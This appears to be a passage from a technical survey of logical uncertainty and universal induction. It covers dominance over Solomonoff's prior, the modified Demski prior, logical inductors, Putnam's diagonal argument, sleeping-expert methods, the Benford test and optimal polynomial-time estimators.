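To see this, consider a machine that ignores its input. After printing a string y, it waits until the estimates of M(y0) and M(y1) total at least 2^(−200), then prints the bit with the lower estimate. Each time, at least 2^(−201) of M's probability is on the branch the machine doesn't take. These branches don't overlap, so the machine stalls after at most 2^201 bits.

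Let y now be its final output, and suppose the machine's code has 120 bits. Then M(y) is at least 2^(−120), while M(y0) and M(y1) together are at most 2^(−200). A measure that dominates M with constant C gives y at least C·2^(−120) and has to divide all of this between y0 and y1. One of them receives at least C·2^(−121), which is at least C·2^79 times its probability under M. Replacing 2^(−200) by 2^(−400) adds only a few bits to the code, so the ratio can be made as large as we like. ∎

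Strict dominance alone is therefore a weak distinction, since a measure gets it just by not leaking probability. The result about separating sequences is stronger because M's total over Sₙ tends to 0 even though its total over all strings of length n stays above a fixed positive number. The argument about leaks does not show whether the normalized version also gives the separating sequences probability 0.

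Normalization affects prediction. In *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) consider sequences in which only some bits follow a rule, such as a sequence whose even bits each repeat the bit before while its odd bits are arbitrary. They prove that if a program that halts on every input predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is never wrong, the normalized version's probability for those bits tends to 1. Without normalization, M's probability can fail to tend to 1 even for the repeated bits. In such a case, M keeps giving substantial probability to the sequence ending there rather than to the wrong bit, since the normalized probability of the right bit tends to 1. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that their theorem fails for a predictor that abstains by running forever.

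### Conditioning M on theorems

The first method Demski considered for reasoning about logic uses M itself. It lets bit n record whether sentence n is true, and conditions M on more facts each day as a proof search finds them. Demski rejected this method, but cousin_it (2018) argued in *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)* that it would work surprisingly well.

Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this approach can't be relied on to give approximately coherent beliefs, because the probability that M gives to the growing conjunction of facts tends to 0. This happens only if the facts do more than set the bits of axioms or theorems to 1, because the sequence of all 1s satisfies any number of such facts and M gives it a fixed positive probability. In cousin_it's proposal, the facts also set the bits of refuted sentences to 0. The sequences that fit all the facts then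 separate the theorems of PA from the sentences it refutes, and M gives these sequences probability 0 by the same vote as before.

As the probability M gives to the facts tends to 0, its total loss grows without limit, while a predictor that was certain of every fact would lose nothing. M(x) also tends to 0 on noisy data, but M still predicts well there because the probability under the true source falls with it. The probability of the facts under P∞ stays above a positive minimum, which is why conditioning works for logical inductors.

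The argument for the proposal was that M learns every computable regularity, including relations between bits such as "if A and 'A implies B' are provable, then so is B". In a comment, Vanessa Kosoy asked for a proof. She pointed out that the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues covers predicting the next bit when all earlier bits are known. Nobody had shown that when a rule makes two future bits equal, M gives them the same probability before either is known.

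cousin_it then retracted the claim and identified the mistaken assumption behind it, that a hypothesis with positive prior probability must approach certainty if the data keep agreeing with it. For a counterexample, take an equal mixture of two measures. Under the first, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips, and under the second, the roles are reversed. Now feed this mixture a sequence of 0s. The hypothesis "all even bits are 0" starts at probability 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after the first bit, returns to 1/2 after the second, and alternates between these values forever. The second measure predicts the same data equally well without implying the hypothesis. Whether M itself can fail in this way remained open in the exchange, so Kosoy had found an unproved step, not a refutation of the conclusion.

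Wei Dai raised a separate objection in the same discussion. A short program could search all proofs of up to 10^100 symbols, print the right bit for every sentence it settles, and toss a coin for the rest. It would fit every fact anyone could feed to M, so programs of this type would come to dominate the posterior. They would give probability 1/2 to any sentence whose shortest proof or refutation was longer than 10^100 symbols, however strong the evidence from similar sentences.

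Scott Garrabrant's replies concerned how Bayesian mixtures combine hypotheses. Suppose every even bit is 1 and no program can predict the odd bits. Add to the mixture a hypothesis that predicts every odd bit correctly but sometimes gives an even bit a 90% chance of being 0. Each such error divides its weight by ten relative to a rival that predicts the even bits correctly and gives each odd bit a 50% chance of being 1. Each odd bit doubles its relative weight, so four odd bits more than make up for an error, and the mixture may never settle on the pattern in the even bits. cousin_it answered that this was a complaint about Bayesian updating in general. Garrabrant agreed, but only for cases in which the prior gives the real world probability 0. The truths of arithmetic are such a case for M.

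## What dominance guarantees for prediction

Dominance compares the probabilities of whole strings, but a predictor has to give a probability for each bit before it arrives. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions converge to the true probabilities when a computable random process generates the data. His proof needs only dominance, so it also works for the modified Demski prior and for P∞.

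### The convergence bound

Suppose a source generates bits according to a measure μ, and P is a measure that dominates μ with constant C. Let pₜ be the probability that μ gives to a 1 at position t, given the earlier bits, and let qₜ be the probability that P gives to it. If we measure loss with natural logarithms, P's expected extra loss on this bit is

pₜ ln(pₜ/qₜ) + (1 − pₜ) ln((1 − pₜ)/(1 − qₜ)).

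By Pinsker's inequality, this is at least 2(pₜ − qₜ)². Dominance limits P's total extra loss on every string to ln(1/C), so the expected total can't exceed ln(1/C) either. Adding up the squared differences therefore gives

E[(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + …] ≤ ½ ln(1/C),

where E is the average over sequences from the source. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, derive bounds of this kind for any mixture that dominates the source, with squared differences as one of several ways to measure the error.

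With the standard weights, M dominates a computable measure μ with constant 2^(−K(μ)). The modified Demski prior dominates M with constant 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of the translator's code, so the right-hand side for this prior is about 0.35 × (K(μ) + ℓ). For P∞, we replace ℓ with log2(1/C), where C is the unknown constant with which P∞ dominates M.

Suppose a coin lands True, written as 1, 30% of the time. If the coin's measure has a complexity of 50 bits and the translator's code has 100 bits, the bound for the modified prior is about 52. Each prediction that is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such predictions is at most 5,200, however long the sequence is.

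Dominance also limits the number of wrong guesses. Someone who knows the bias always guesses 0 and is wrong 30% of the time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that if the true probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least ε, then guessing with P produces at most ln(1/C)/ε more errors in expectation than guessing with μ. Here ln(1/C) is about 104 and ε is 0.2, so the bound is about 520 extra expected errors in total. For a source closer to a fair coin, the number of extra errors can keep growing, but no faster than the square root of the informed guesser's error count.

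### What the source must be like

The bound assumes that μ is computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities to any accuracy. It does not assume that the bits are independent or that the source stays the same over time, so it also holds for a coin whose bias changes at every prime-numbered toss.

The guarantee does not cover a sequence that always goes against P∞'s predictions, like the one built earlier against M's, because dominance implies that no program can print it.

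A coin whose bias is an incomputable number also violates the assumption, but less seriously. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows that M's average error on such a coin still tends to zero, because M dominates the measure of every coin with a rational bias, and rational biases can be arbitrarily close to the true one. M also dominates Laplace's rule, which estimates the bias from the observed frequency. For a bias near 0.3, the rule's expected extra loss over a million tosses is only about 9 bits. A predictor that dominates M adds at most a constant to this loss, though the total keeps growing slowly with the number of tosses.

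For a computable source μ, the sum of squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities is finite with probability 1, so the differences tend to 0 with probability 1. Chernov and colleagues note that M's predictions can still oscillate around the true probabilities forever on some sequences that are random for μ by Martin-Löf's definition, the usual one. The sequences where this happens have total probability 0 under μ.

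The most restrictive assumption in practice is that μ describes every bit. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of learning to tell black-and-white films from colour films. The classifier may be simple, but the data stream contains both films and labels, so the bound depends on the complexity of a measure that generates the films too.

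For M itself, with its predictions rescaled to sum to 1, they prove bounds that depend only on the rule for the predictable bits. If a program of k bits can check whether a string fits the rule, the squared errors on the bits the rule determines sum to at most a constant times k⁴ × 4^k. If the program runs within a fixed computable time limit, the bound improves to a constant times k³(log k)⁴. The sum of the unsquared errors can be unbounded, whereas for a fully computable sequence it is at most proportional to k.

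These results do not extend to every predictor that dominates M. Let R be any measure that dominates M, and build a sequence by repeatedly appending 00 or 11, whichever has the lower probability under R. Each pair at least halves R's probability for the string, so after 40 bits it is at most 2^(−20). Let Q be a measure that gives every fourth bit of this sequence probability 1/2 and the remaining bits probability 1. After 40 bits, Q's probability for the string is 2^(−10).

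The average of R and Q still dominates M, since it is at least half of R. But after 40 bits, Q has at least 1,024 times as much weight in the average as R, and this ratio keeps growing. The average therefore gives every fourth bit a probability that tends to 1/2, although each of those bits repeats the one before. The proof by Bauwens and Kuznetsov doesn't settle whether P∞ can fail in this way, because it relies on approximating M from below, and P∞ has no such approximation.

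### Programs that start late

The coin that lands True 30% of the time is a computable source, so the modified Demski prior must learn its bias. Demski at first argued that it would not. Programs in the modified process can leave bits out, and he thought the ones that left out the early bits would come to outweigh the ones that had learned from them.

Suppose we have seen 200 tosses, 60 of them True. Consider first the programs that turn their coin flips into a random sequence with a 30% bias and print a sentence for every toss. The probability that such a program's sentences all agree with the data is

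0.3^60 × 0.7^140 ≈ 2^(−176).

Programs with other biases assign the 200 observed tosses a lower probability, which is 2^(−200) for a fair coin. Among programs that print a sentence for every toss, those with about the right bias therefore gain weight relative to the rest, and they predict toss 201 well.

Some programs print nothing about the first 200 tosses. Such a program can run any other program and delete the sentences about those tosses, but it must contain the number 201. A self-delimiting description of a number n takes at most about 2 log2(n) bits plus a constant, so 201 takes about 15 bits, ignoring the constant. These programs therefore have a probability of roughly 2^(−15), and no observation so far can contradict them. They outweigh the full predictors by a factor of about 2^161.

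Toss 201 is the first that the silent programs say anything about, so the data have not selected among them. Those with a 30% bias make up the same share of the group as they did at the start. If the group initially gives True a probability of 1/2, it still does. Toss 201 will then test these programs, but by that time another group, silent until toss 202, has taken over. (The argument was only a sketch, since it did not rule out that programs which predict some of the tosses would make up for this.)

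If these were the prior's actual predictions, they would be off by 0.2 forever, but the convergence bound allows only finitely many such errors in expectation. In *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, Demski explains that his argument works for only one of the two ways to update the prior on observations.

One way is to add the observed tosses to PA as axioms and restart the process. Each list of sentences then only has to be consistent with the observations, so a silent program passes automatically. In this case, the silent programs do outweigh the others.

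The other way is Bayesian conditioning. We run the process on PA alone and keep only the runs that match all 200 observed tosses. A run that starts with a silent program's list still has to settle those tosses through later draws. The probability that those draws match the data is again about 2^(−176), so the probability of the whole run is about 2^(−15) × 2^(−176) = 2^(−191). The full predictors contribute about 2^(−176), so the silent programs' share is about 2^(−15), which has a negligible effect on the prediction for toss 201. If the silent program's list also included claims about later tosses, the later draws would have to agree with those too, making its share even smaller.

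A process with only four possible lists shows the difference exactly. Let each draw produce one of these with probability 1/4:

- "b1", "b2"
- "not b1", "not b2"
- "b2"
- "not b2"

If the third list comes first, the process can later accept only the first list's claim about b1, so b1 is true. If the fourth comes first, b1 is false for the same reason. The two bits therefore agree in every run, and the probability of b2 conditional on b1 is 1. But if we add "b1" as an axiom and start again, the process rejects the second list and accepts whichever of the other three comes first. Two of these make b2 true, so the probability of b2 is 2/3.

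The dominance theorem concerns the conditional probability P(x1)/P(x). It gives no bound for predictions from a prior that we rebuild after every toss. Conditioning and rebuilding can also give different results for logical inductors. Conditioning a logical inductor on finitely many observed bits gives a logical inductor over the theory extended with those bits, but an inductor built directly for that theory may have different limiting beliefs.

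*The Two-Update Problem Part 1* reports that Demski and Garrabrant found this gap in every prior they considered. For a finite set of axioms, we could close the gap by defining the prior over the larger theory as the conditional prior. The post argues that this doesn't address the underlying problem, because the approximations of these priors still use each new proof as a filter.

### A frequency given as a single fact

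Hahn's example of the 10^100 sentences, exactly 90% of them true, also depends on what we update on. The sentences are φ(1), φ(2) and so on, where φ is a symbol that no axiom constrains. If we observed their truth values one at a time and they behaved like tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the convergence bound would apply, and the modified prior would learn the frequency. In the example, we update only on the statement that exactly 90% of the sentences are true.

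Christiano objects that the original Demski prior still gives sentences with short names a probability of about 1/2. Hahn points out that this objection also applies to cases that look arbitrary. Let c be the last 100 digits of the whole-number part of 7^(7^(7^7)) × π. Nobody could work out these digits, and they have no apparent connection to φ. But the definition of c is short, so the process tends to settle φ(c) early, while either answer is still possible.

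Suppose there are only three symbols, a, b and c, and the fact is "exactly one of a, b and c is true". The process settles a first, then b, then c, with equal chances whenever both answers are possible. With the fact as an axiom, a is true with probability 1/2, and b and c with probability 1/4 each. If we condition on the fact instead, three of the eight equally likely outcomes remain, so each symbol is true with probability 1/3, as symmetry suggests.

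Conditioning does not always solve the problem, because the process can also draw the fact itself as a sentence. Suppose it settles a first, then the fact, then b and c. Conditional on the fact, a again has probability 1/2, and b and c each have probability 1/4.

Hahn's example resembles this second case. The probability that 10^100 fair coin flips give exactly 90% heads is about 2^(−5 × 10^99), but the statement that they do is short and has a much higher chance of being drawn early. In most runs where the statement is true, it will therefore be true because it was drawn early rather than because of lucky flips, and conditioning does not restore the symmetry.

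Hahn's figure of 1/2 is an estimate, because it leaves out other short sentences that the process may draw. One is "φ(n) is true unless n is divisible by 10", which implies the 90% statement. Conditioning on the 90% statement raises the probability of every rule that implies it. The probability of φ(c) is an average over runs with different rules and runs with none, and nobody in the exchange calculated it.

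Hahn lists several possible remedies. One is to draw groups of sentences together, as the modified prior later did. Under that prior, a program can randomly choose an arrangement in which exactly 90% of the sentences are true and print all of it. Such programs give φ(c) a probability of 0.9. But other programs print only the 90% statement and leave the rest to later draws, so the overall probability depends on the code lengths of both kinds of program.

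The remedy that Hahn considers most promising is to replace the fact "90% of the sentences are true" with "a sentence drawn with the generator's own probabilities is true with probability 90%". Sentences with short names then count for more in the statistic, just as they do in the process. For this to work, the language needs symbols that refer to the generator's probabilities.

### Facts that the axioms already settle

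None of this covers sentences such as "the nth decimal digit of π is 0, 1 or 2". Like the coin, they appear to be true about 30% of the time, but PA proves or refutes each of them, so every coherent assignment gives them probability 1 or 0. Dominance over M on fresh predicates therefore implies nothing new about them. We want to know which probabilities an approximation gives them before it finds a proof or refutation.

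According to *Modified Demski Prior Problem*, the silent-program argument first arose in this setting. Conditioning does not solve the problem here, because the approximations of the modified prior check each list against what PA proves, and every digit they compute acts as a new axiom. After 200 digits, the full predictors have again fallen to about 2^(−176), while the silent programs are still at 2^(−15).

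This is compatible with the earlier result that the approximations learn any sequence of theorems that a program can list quickly, because a list of theorems never conflicts with a proof. But a program that predicts digits statistically eventually prints a false sentence, and the process then discards that program's whole list.

*Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior* states two informal conjectures about this. They concern computable sequences for which the reasoner has time to calculate all the earlier values, but not the next one, before it has to predict.

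The first conjecture is that "natural" approximations of the modified prior fail on such sequences, because they reward programs for making no prediction. Christiano pointed out that learning from "sleeping experts", or predictors that may abstain, is a standard method for this situation.

The second conjecture is that the modified prior can succeed if it conditions on what PA proves instead of starting with PA's axioms. The digits would then be observations, like the coin tosses, and silent programs would lose weight for the digits they left out.

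One program in the prior gives a reason to doubt the second conjecture. It prints the axioms of PA. If its code has 300 bits, it has a probability of at least 2^(−300), and it keeps all of it, because everything we condition on follows from those axioms. After 400 digits, the statistical predictors have fallen to about 2^(−353). From then on, runs that begin with PA's axioms contribute the most. In these runs, an approximation can't yet determine what the axioms imply about digit 401, so the digit depends on later draws, which the first 400 digits filter just as before. This resembles Wei Dai's objection to conditioning M on theorems. It doesn't refute the conjecture, because the conjecture doesn't specify the approximation, and a better one might avoid the problem.

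*The Two-Update Problem Part 1* describes Christiano's "paradox of ignorance", which gives a reason to want proofs to count as evidence. Two reasoners have the same prior and want to know whether every number has a certain property. Every number does, but PA can't prove it. Both can use a machine that checks one number at a time and gets slower as the numbers grow. The reasoner with more computing power has already proved the first million cases, and the weaker one has proved only the first ten. When the machine confirms the first thousand, the weaker reasoner gets 990 new pieces of evidence, while the stronger one learns nothing because it already gave those cases probability 1. The stronger reasoner's extra computing power seems to have put it at a disadvantage.

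The paradox would disappear if proving a case raised the probability of the generalization as much as observing it does. *The Two-Update Problem Monotonicity* contains a partial result for the original Demski prior: adding consequences of a sentence to the base theory never lowers that sentence's probability. This is because in any run where the sentence ends up true, everything the process kept is consistent with the sentence, and so with its consequences. If we add the consequences as axioms and use the same draws, the process makes the same choices, and the sentence is still true.

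However, the probability may rise by less than it should. In the process with four lists, "b1 and b2" has probability 1/2. It rises to 1 if we condition on b1, but only to 2/3 if we add b1 as an axiom.

*The Two-Update Problem Part 2* tries to treat every proof as an ordinary observation by starting from a prior that ignores logic. The simplest such prior gives each sentence an independent probability of 1/2, and we then rule out combinations of truth values as we find proofs against them. This fails because the order of the proof search can push the probability of an undecidable sentence φ towards 0 or 1. Each proof that φ implies "φ or ψ", for some new ψ, rules out half of the cases in which φ is true, and so halves the odds of φ. Ten such proofs reduce the odds from 1:1 to 1:1024. Each proof that "φ and ψ" implies φ, again for some new ψ, doubles them.

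A mixture over machines with an oracle for the halting problem would give consistent theories positive probability, so it could be conditioned on logic. But no program can approximate it, even with estimates that may rise and fall.

*The Two-Update Problem Part 3* suggests "backup machines", which assign true or false to every sentence and can later change an answer, but only finitely many times. Such a machine always makes a prediction, because whatever is on its tape counts as one. These machines can also represent complete consistent theories, which M's machines can't do with positive probability. The post leaves open whether conditioning them on logic gives a distribution that any program can approximate.

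## What can be guaranteed at finite times

On day n, a reasoner has only that day's prices Pₙ, not the limit P∞. The definition of a logical inductor does not restrict the prices of any single day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is.

A logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices on the first million days are replaced with any others. Suppose an efficient trader exploited the altered market. We could write the altered prices it uses into its program and run it on the original market, where it would place the same orders. From day 1,000,001 on, it would also pay the same prices for them. It trades only finitely many shares in the first million days, so its net worth in the two markets would differ by at most a fixed amount. It would therefore exploit the original market too, but no efficient trader can exploit a logical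 inductor.

The altered prices could give every string probability 0 for a million days. Both markets have the same P∞, so the dominance theorem holds for both with the same constant, and we can't use it to decide which one to trust on day 1,000.

Prices can also be inconsistent without any tampering. Suppose a market needs more than 17 days to learn that "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ. On day 17 it might price "φ and ψ" at 12 cents and ψ at 1 cent, and the ratio would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%. The formal definition caps such ratios at 1, but a reasoner who predicts the next bit from Pₙ(x1)/Pₙ(x) has no guarantee that the ratio on a given day is any more sensible.

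A known rate of convergence would solve this problem, since the reasoner could wait until the prices were close enough to their limits. But no program can compute such a rate. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every whole number b, a day f(φ, b) after which the price of φ stays above 1 − 1/b if Γ proves φ. A second program could then decide whether Γ proves φ by running two searches side by side:

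- It looks for a proof of φ, and answers yes if it finds one.
- It looks for a number b and a day later than f(φ, b) on which the price of φ is at most 1 − 1/b, and answers no if it finds them.

If φ is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If φ is not a theorem, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of φ below 1, so the search through the prices eventually succeeds. For a theory such as PA, no program can decide provability, so f is not computable.

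The number of days is also a poor measure of time. A logical inductor that computes for longer each day may need fewer days to converge, and nobody has worked out the trade-off. The definition of the algorithm described earlier doesn't fix its running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The argument about f concerns theorems, whereas Γ never proves or refutes a string of fresh predicates. For strings, the obstacle is Putnam's diagonal argument, which *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg 2018) traces to Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap believed that mechanical procedures could often determine how strongly observations support a prediction. Putnam replied that such a method should satisfy two conditions, and proved that none can satisfy both. In Sterkenburg's later formulation, the conditions are that the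 method learns every computable pattern and is itself computable.

The same construction, used earlier to prove that M is not computable, works against any computable predictor p. A program computes each of p's forecasts and writes the bit with the lower probability, or 1 if there is a tie. In every round p loses at least one bit, while the program, used as a predictor, loses nothing. If the program can only approximate p's probabilities, it can choose a bit whose probability is at most 0.51, and p still loses more than 0.97 bits per round.

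The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Laplace's rule gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k 1s in n bits. Suppose we always write the bit the rule makes less likely, and write 1 when the two are tied. The probability of a 1 starts at 1/2, so we write 1. It rises to 2/3, so we write 0, which brings it back to 1/2. Continuing in this way gives 101010…, on which Laplace's rule keeps doing worse than coin-flip guessing.

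After n rounds, p's cumulative loss is at least n bits greater than that of the measure that assigns the sequence probability 1. No constant bounds this difference, so p does not dominate that measure. Since p was arbitrary, no computable measure dominates all computable measures.

Pₙ has no computable rate of convergence on strings. If a program could compute, for any string x and any distance, a day from which Pₙ(x) stays within that distance of P∞(x), it could compute P∞(x) to any accuracy. P∞ restricted to strings would then be a computable measure. But it dominates M, and therefore every computable measure, and by Putnam's argument no computable measure can do that.

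A reasoner that predicts bit n from the prices of day g(n), where g is any computable function, is a computable predictor, however fast g grows. It therefore loses at least about one bit per round on some computable sequence, which limits every practical use of the prices. Sterkenburg makes the same point about approximations to M. Issuing a forecast requires stopping the approximation at some stage. If a program decides when to stop, the resulting predictor is computable and no longer universal, and if no program can decide, nobody has an effective method for deciding.

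### Rivals with less time

The construction has to run p in every round, so it takes at least as long as p does. A rival with much less time than p can't use it. We might therefore aim for a predictor that does nearly as well as every program with a smaller time allowance. Scott Garrabrant called this problem bounded Solomonoff induction. (Another approach, which changes the prior instead of the set of rivals, is to penalise programs for their running time.)

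In Garrabrant's version, the nth bit of the sequence is E(n), the output of a program E on input n. In round n, the predictor receives the code of E and has to give a probability that E(n) = 1, so all of its uncertainty is logical. The predictor may take time on the order of A(n)², and we compare it with programs that take time on the order of A(n). The function A must grow so fast that A(n + 1) is much larger than A(n)². One example is A(n) = 2^(3^n), which is about 134 million for n = 3 and about 2.4 × 10^24 for n = 4.

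Garrabrant distinguished three levels of difficulty by how long E takes. The question of whether a certain digit of π is 0, 1 or 2 can illustrate all three.

- At level 1, E(n) finishes within A(n + 1) steps. For example, E(n) might run a fixed program that prints the digits of π for nearly that long, and check the last digit printed. In round n the predictor can't get that far, but it has time to compute all the earlier answers.
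- At level 2, E(n) always finishes, but possibly much later. Suppose it runs the same program for A(10n) steps. In round 100, the predictor can then compute only the first 10 of the 99 earlier answers.
- At level 3, E(n) may run forever, and we score the predictor only where E finishes. For example, E(n) might search π for the first run of n consecutive 7s and check the digit that follows. Nobody knows whether π contains such a run for every n.

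If no quick method predicts these digits, the sensible probability is 30% in each case. Level 3 also includes what a theory proves. We can let E(n) return 1 if PA proves the nth sentence, return 0 if PA refutes it, and run forever if PA does neither.

### Sleeping experts

*Subsequence Induction (draft)* describes a nearly complete solution to Level 1. The solution uses a standard technique for combining forecasts from "sleeping experts", which need not predict in every round. Here the experts are programs, and a program is asleep in any round where it doesn't print a probability within the time limit.

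Each program starts with a positive weight. In each round, the predictor takes the weighted average of the forecasts from the programs that are awake. One program always gives a forecast, so the average is always defined. Once the answer is known, the predictor multiplies each awake program's weight by the probability that the program assigned to the right answer, and each sleeping program's weight by the probability that the predictor itself assigned to that answer.

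Suppose two programs start with equal weights. One always predicts 50%, while the other sleeps in odd rounds and predicts 90% in even rounds. In round 1 the predictor outputs 50%, and both weights halve whatever the answer is. In round 2 it outputs 70%, the average of 50% and 90%. If the answer is 1, the second program's share of the weight rises to about 64%. That share doesn't change in round 3, when the program sleeps, and in round 4 the predictor outputs about 76%.

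Silent programs can't gain most of the weight here, because a program is penalized exactly as much for making no prediction as for agreeing with the predictor, although they could in approximations of the modified Demski prior.

The guarantee has a short proof. Since a sleeping program counts as agreeing with the predictor, the predictor's forecast is also the weighted average over all the programs, asleep or awake. Each round therefore multiplies the total weight by the probability that the predictor gave to the right answer. After any number of rounds, the product of these probabilities equals the remaining total weight divided by the initial total.

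The remaining total is at least the weight of any one program. That weight is the program's initial weight, times the probabilities it gave to the right answers while awake, times the predictor's own probabilities for the rounds in between. Dividing both sides by the predictor's probabilities for those rounds gives

(predictor's product while the program was awake) ≥ C × (program's product while awake),

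where C is the program's share of the initial weight. ∎

A program with an initial share of 1/1024 never gets more than 10 bits ahead of the predictor on the rounds that program predicts. In practice, the predictor adds programs gradually to keep the calculation finite, so C has to be large enough to cover the rounds before a program is added. For the level 1 digits of π, one program always predicts 30%, so the predictor's total loss stays within a constant of that program's.

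A comment on *Subsequence Induction (draft)* compares the method to a prediction market, in which programs bet on questions they choose at prices set by the predictor. Logical inductors have the same structure. Level 1 adds the condition that every bet pays out before the next one starts. The draft reports that all attempts to extend the method beyond this case had failed.

### When answers arrive late

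At level 2, no predictor can have a guarantee of this strength, even against two very simple rivals. One always assigns probability 50% to a 1, and the other always assigns 75%. The second loses about 0.415 bits when the answer is 1 and 2 bits when it is 0.

Suppose the next 1,000 answers are all the same, and the predictor has to make all 1,000 forecasts before it can compute any of them. If it assigns probability q to a 1, its losses for the two possible answers add up to −log2(q) − log2(1 − q), which is at least 2 bits. Over the whole block, its loss if every answer is 1 and its loss if every answer is 0 add up to at least 2,000 bits.

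The program E can simulate the predictor on this block before choosing the answers. If the predictor would lose at least 700 bits when every answer is 1, E makes every answer 1, and the 75% rival loses 415 bits. Otherwise, the predictor would lose more than 1,300 bits when every answer is 0, so E makes every answer 0, and the 50% rival loses 1,000 bits. Either way, the predictor loses at least 285 bits more than one of the rivals.

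E can repeat this with blocks each ten times as long as everything before them, so that no earlier lead over either rival can make up the difference. The predictor's extra loss relative to at least one rival is then unbounded. E always halts because the predictor does, so this is a valid level 2 sequence. The method fails at level 1 because the predictor learns the first answer in a block before it has to predict the second.

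For logical inductors, the known guarantees about late answers are correspondingly weaker. For a sequence of sentences that Γ settles, the average difference between each sentence's price on its own day and its truth value comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, but it may move away from 0 in between. The average over a subsequence converges to 0 if its sentences are spaced widely enough that each answer is available to the market before the next sentence is priced. In the level 2 example about π, rounds 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 would be far enough apart.

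### The Benford test

Another goal is to predict well only on sequences that look random to anyone with the predictor's resources. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from Benford's law, that in many naturally occurring collections of numbers the first digit is d with probability log10(1 + 1/d). The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

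"Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" applies Benford's law to a rapidly growing sequence of powers of 3. The first two are 3³ = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, with 7,625,597,484,987 levels. Probably nobody will ever learn its first digit. The only reasonable probability to give that the digit is a 1 seems to be log10(2), or about 30.1%.

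A program passes the Benford test if it runs within a given time limit and its probabilities for "the nth of these numbers begins with a 1" converge to log10(2). The test is easy to pass by writing log10(2) into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues generalise it. Let T(N) be a time limit, and number all the sentences of set theory. An irreducible pattern with probability p is an infinite set of sentences that meets three conditions:

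- A program can recognise the members of the set within the time limit.
- ZFC proves or refutes each of them.
- No quick way of selecting members finds a subset whose frequency of true sentences strays far from p.

The last condition has a precise form. If a program W of K(W) bits selects members of the set within the time limit, the frequency of true sentences among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than

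c·K(W)·√(log log m)/√m,

where c is a constant for the whole pattern. With c = 1, a 20-bit program and a million sentences, the permitted difference is about 0.03. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the average of m coin flips strays from its expected value. If coin flips decided which sentences were true, the set would be an irreducible pattern with probability 1.

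A program passes the generalised test only if its probabilities converge to p on every irreducible pattern. The claim that the Benford sequence is such a pattern is a conjecture, as is the claim that its first digits follow Benford's law.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a Solomonoff-type algorithm that samples random programs and fails the test. Such a method can fail if it tests programs on old questions with today's time limit. Consider a program that computes the answer if it has time and otherwise outputs 1. It has time for all the old questions, so its record is perfect. After 200 digits of π, the weight of a program that assigns 30% has been multiplied by about 2^(−176), while a program with a perfect record is penalized only for the length of its code. Programs like this end up with most of the weight, and half of them might output 0 where the others output 1. *Asymptotic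 Logical Uncertainty Iterated Resource Bounded Solomonoff Induction* proposes a repair but gives no positive results.

Garrabrant and colleagues instead search for the right reference class. To price sentence N, their algorithm considers programs X that pick out a class containing N, and programs Y that pick out a subset of that class, also containing N. Both must work within the time limit that applied to each sentence at the time. Let F be the frequency of true sentences among the Q members of the subset that the algorithm has been able to settle. A candidate probability P then gets as its penalty the larger of

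K(X) and |F − P|·√Q / (K(Y)·√(log log Q)).

The penalty is high if the class takes many bits to describe, or if a simple subset has a frequency far from P. For each P, the algorithm finds the Y that gives the largest penalty when X is chosen to minimize it. It then picks the P for which this worst case is lowest.

To see why this works, suppose N belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises the pattern. If P is close to p, then choosing X = Z keeps the penalty below some constant, whatever Y is. Now suppose that P differs from p by at least 0.01, and consider Y = Z. Classes with long descriptions already have a penalty above the constant. Only finitely many classes have short descriptions, and in each of them the frequency on the pattern tends to p. As Q grows, |F − P| stays near 0.01 or above while √Q/√(log log Q) grows without limit, so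 the penalty eventually exceeds the constant here too. From then on, the algorithm never chooses a P that is off by 0.01, and the same holds for any other margin. ∎

The algorithm's running time is on the order of T(N)·N⁴·log T(N), only moderately above the time limit for the programs it considers. The algorithm also works at level 3, because it still works when answers arrive late or when ZFC neither proves nor disproves some sentences outside the pattern. But it handles only patterns that look like coin flips, and it isn't designed to obey the laws of probability, even in the limit. The guarantee is also asymptotic, and nobody can say whether a given N is large enough for it to apply.

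### Optimal estimators

In all of these settings, the questions come from a single sequence. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, instead works with random questions, using average-case complexity theory, which studies how well programs do on typical inputs. A reasoner with limited time is uncertain about the answer to a problem it can't solve, so Kosoy treats the answer as a random variable and asks for its expected value.

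For example, let x be the product of two random primes with k digits each, and let f(x) be 1 if the second-last digit of the smaller prime is even, and 0 otherwise. An estimator P that runs in polynomial time is optimal if, for every rival Q that runs in polynomial time,

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the random questions and the error term ε(k) tends to 0 as k grows. If factoring is as hard as it seems, an optimal estimator may be able to do little better than answer 1/2.

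Such an estimator leaves no errors that a quick rule could correct. Suppose S is a quick rule with values between −1 and 1, and its product with the error f(x) − P(x) averages δ. Adding δ·S to the estimates would then reduce the mean squared error by at least δ², so optimality requires δ² ≤ ε. If ε is 0.0001, for example, the average product cannot exceed 0.01 for any such rule. In ordinary probability theory, conditional expectations have this property exactly, with δ = 0. Kosoy finds many such parallels.

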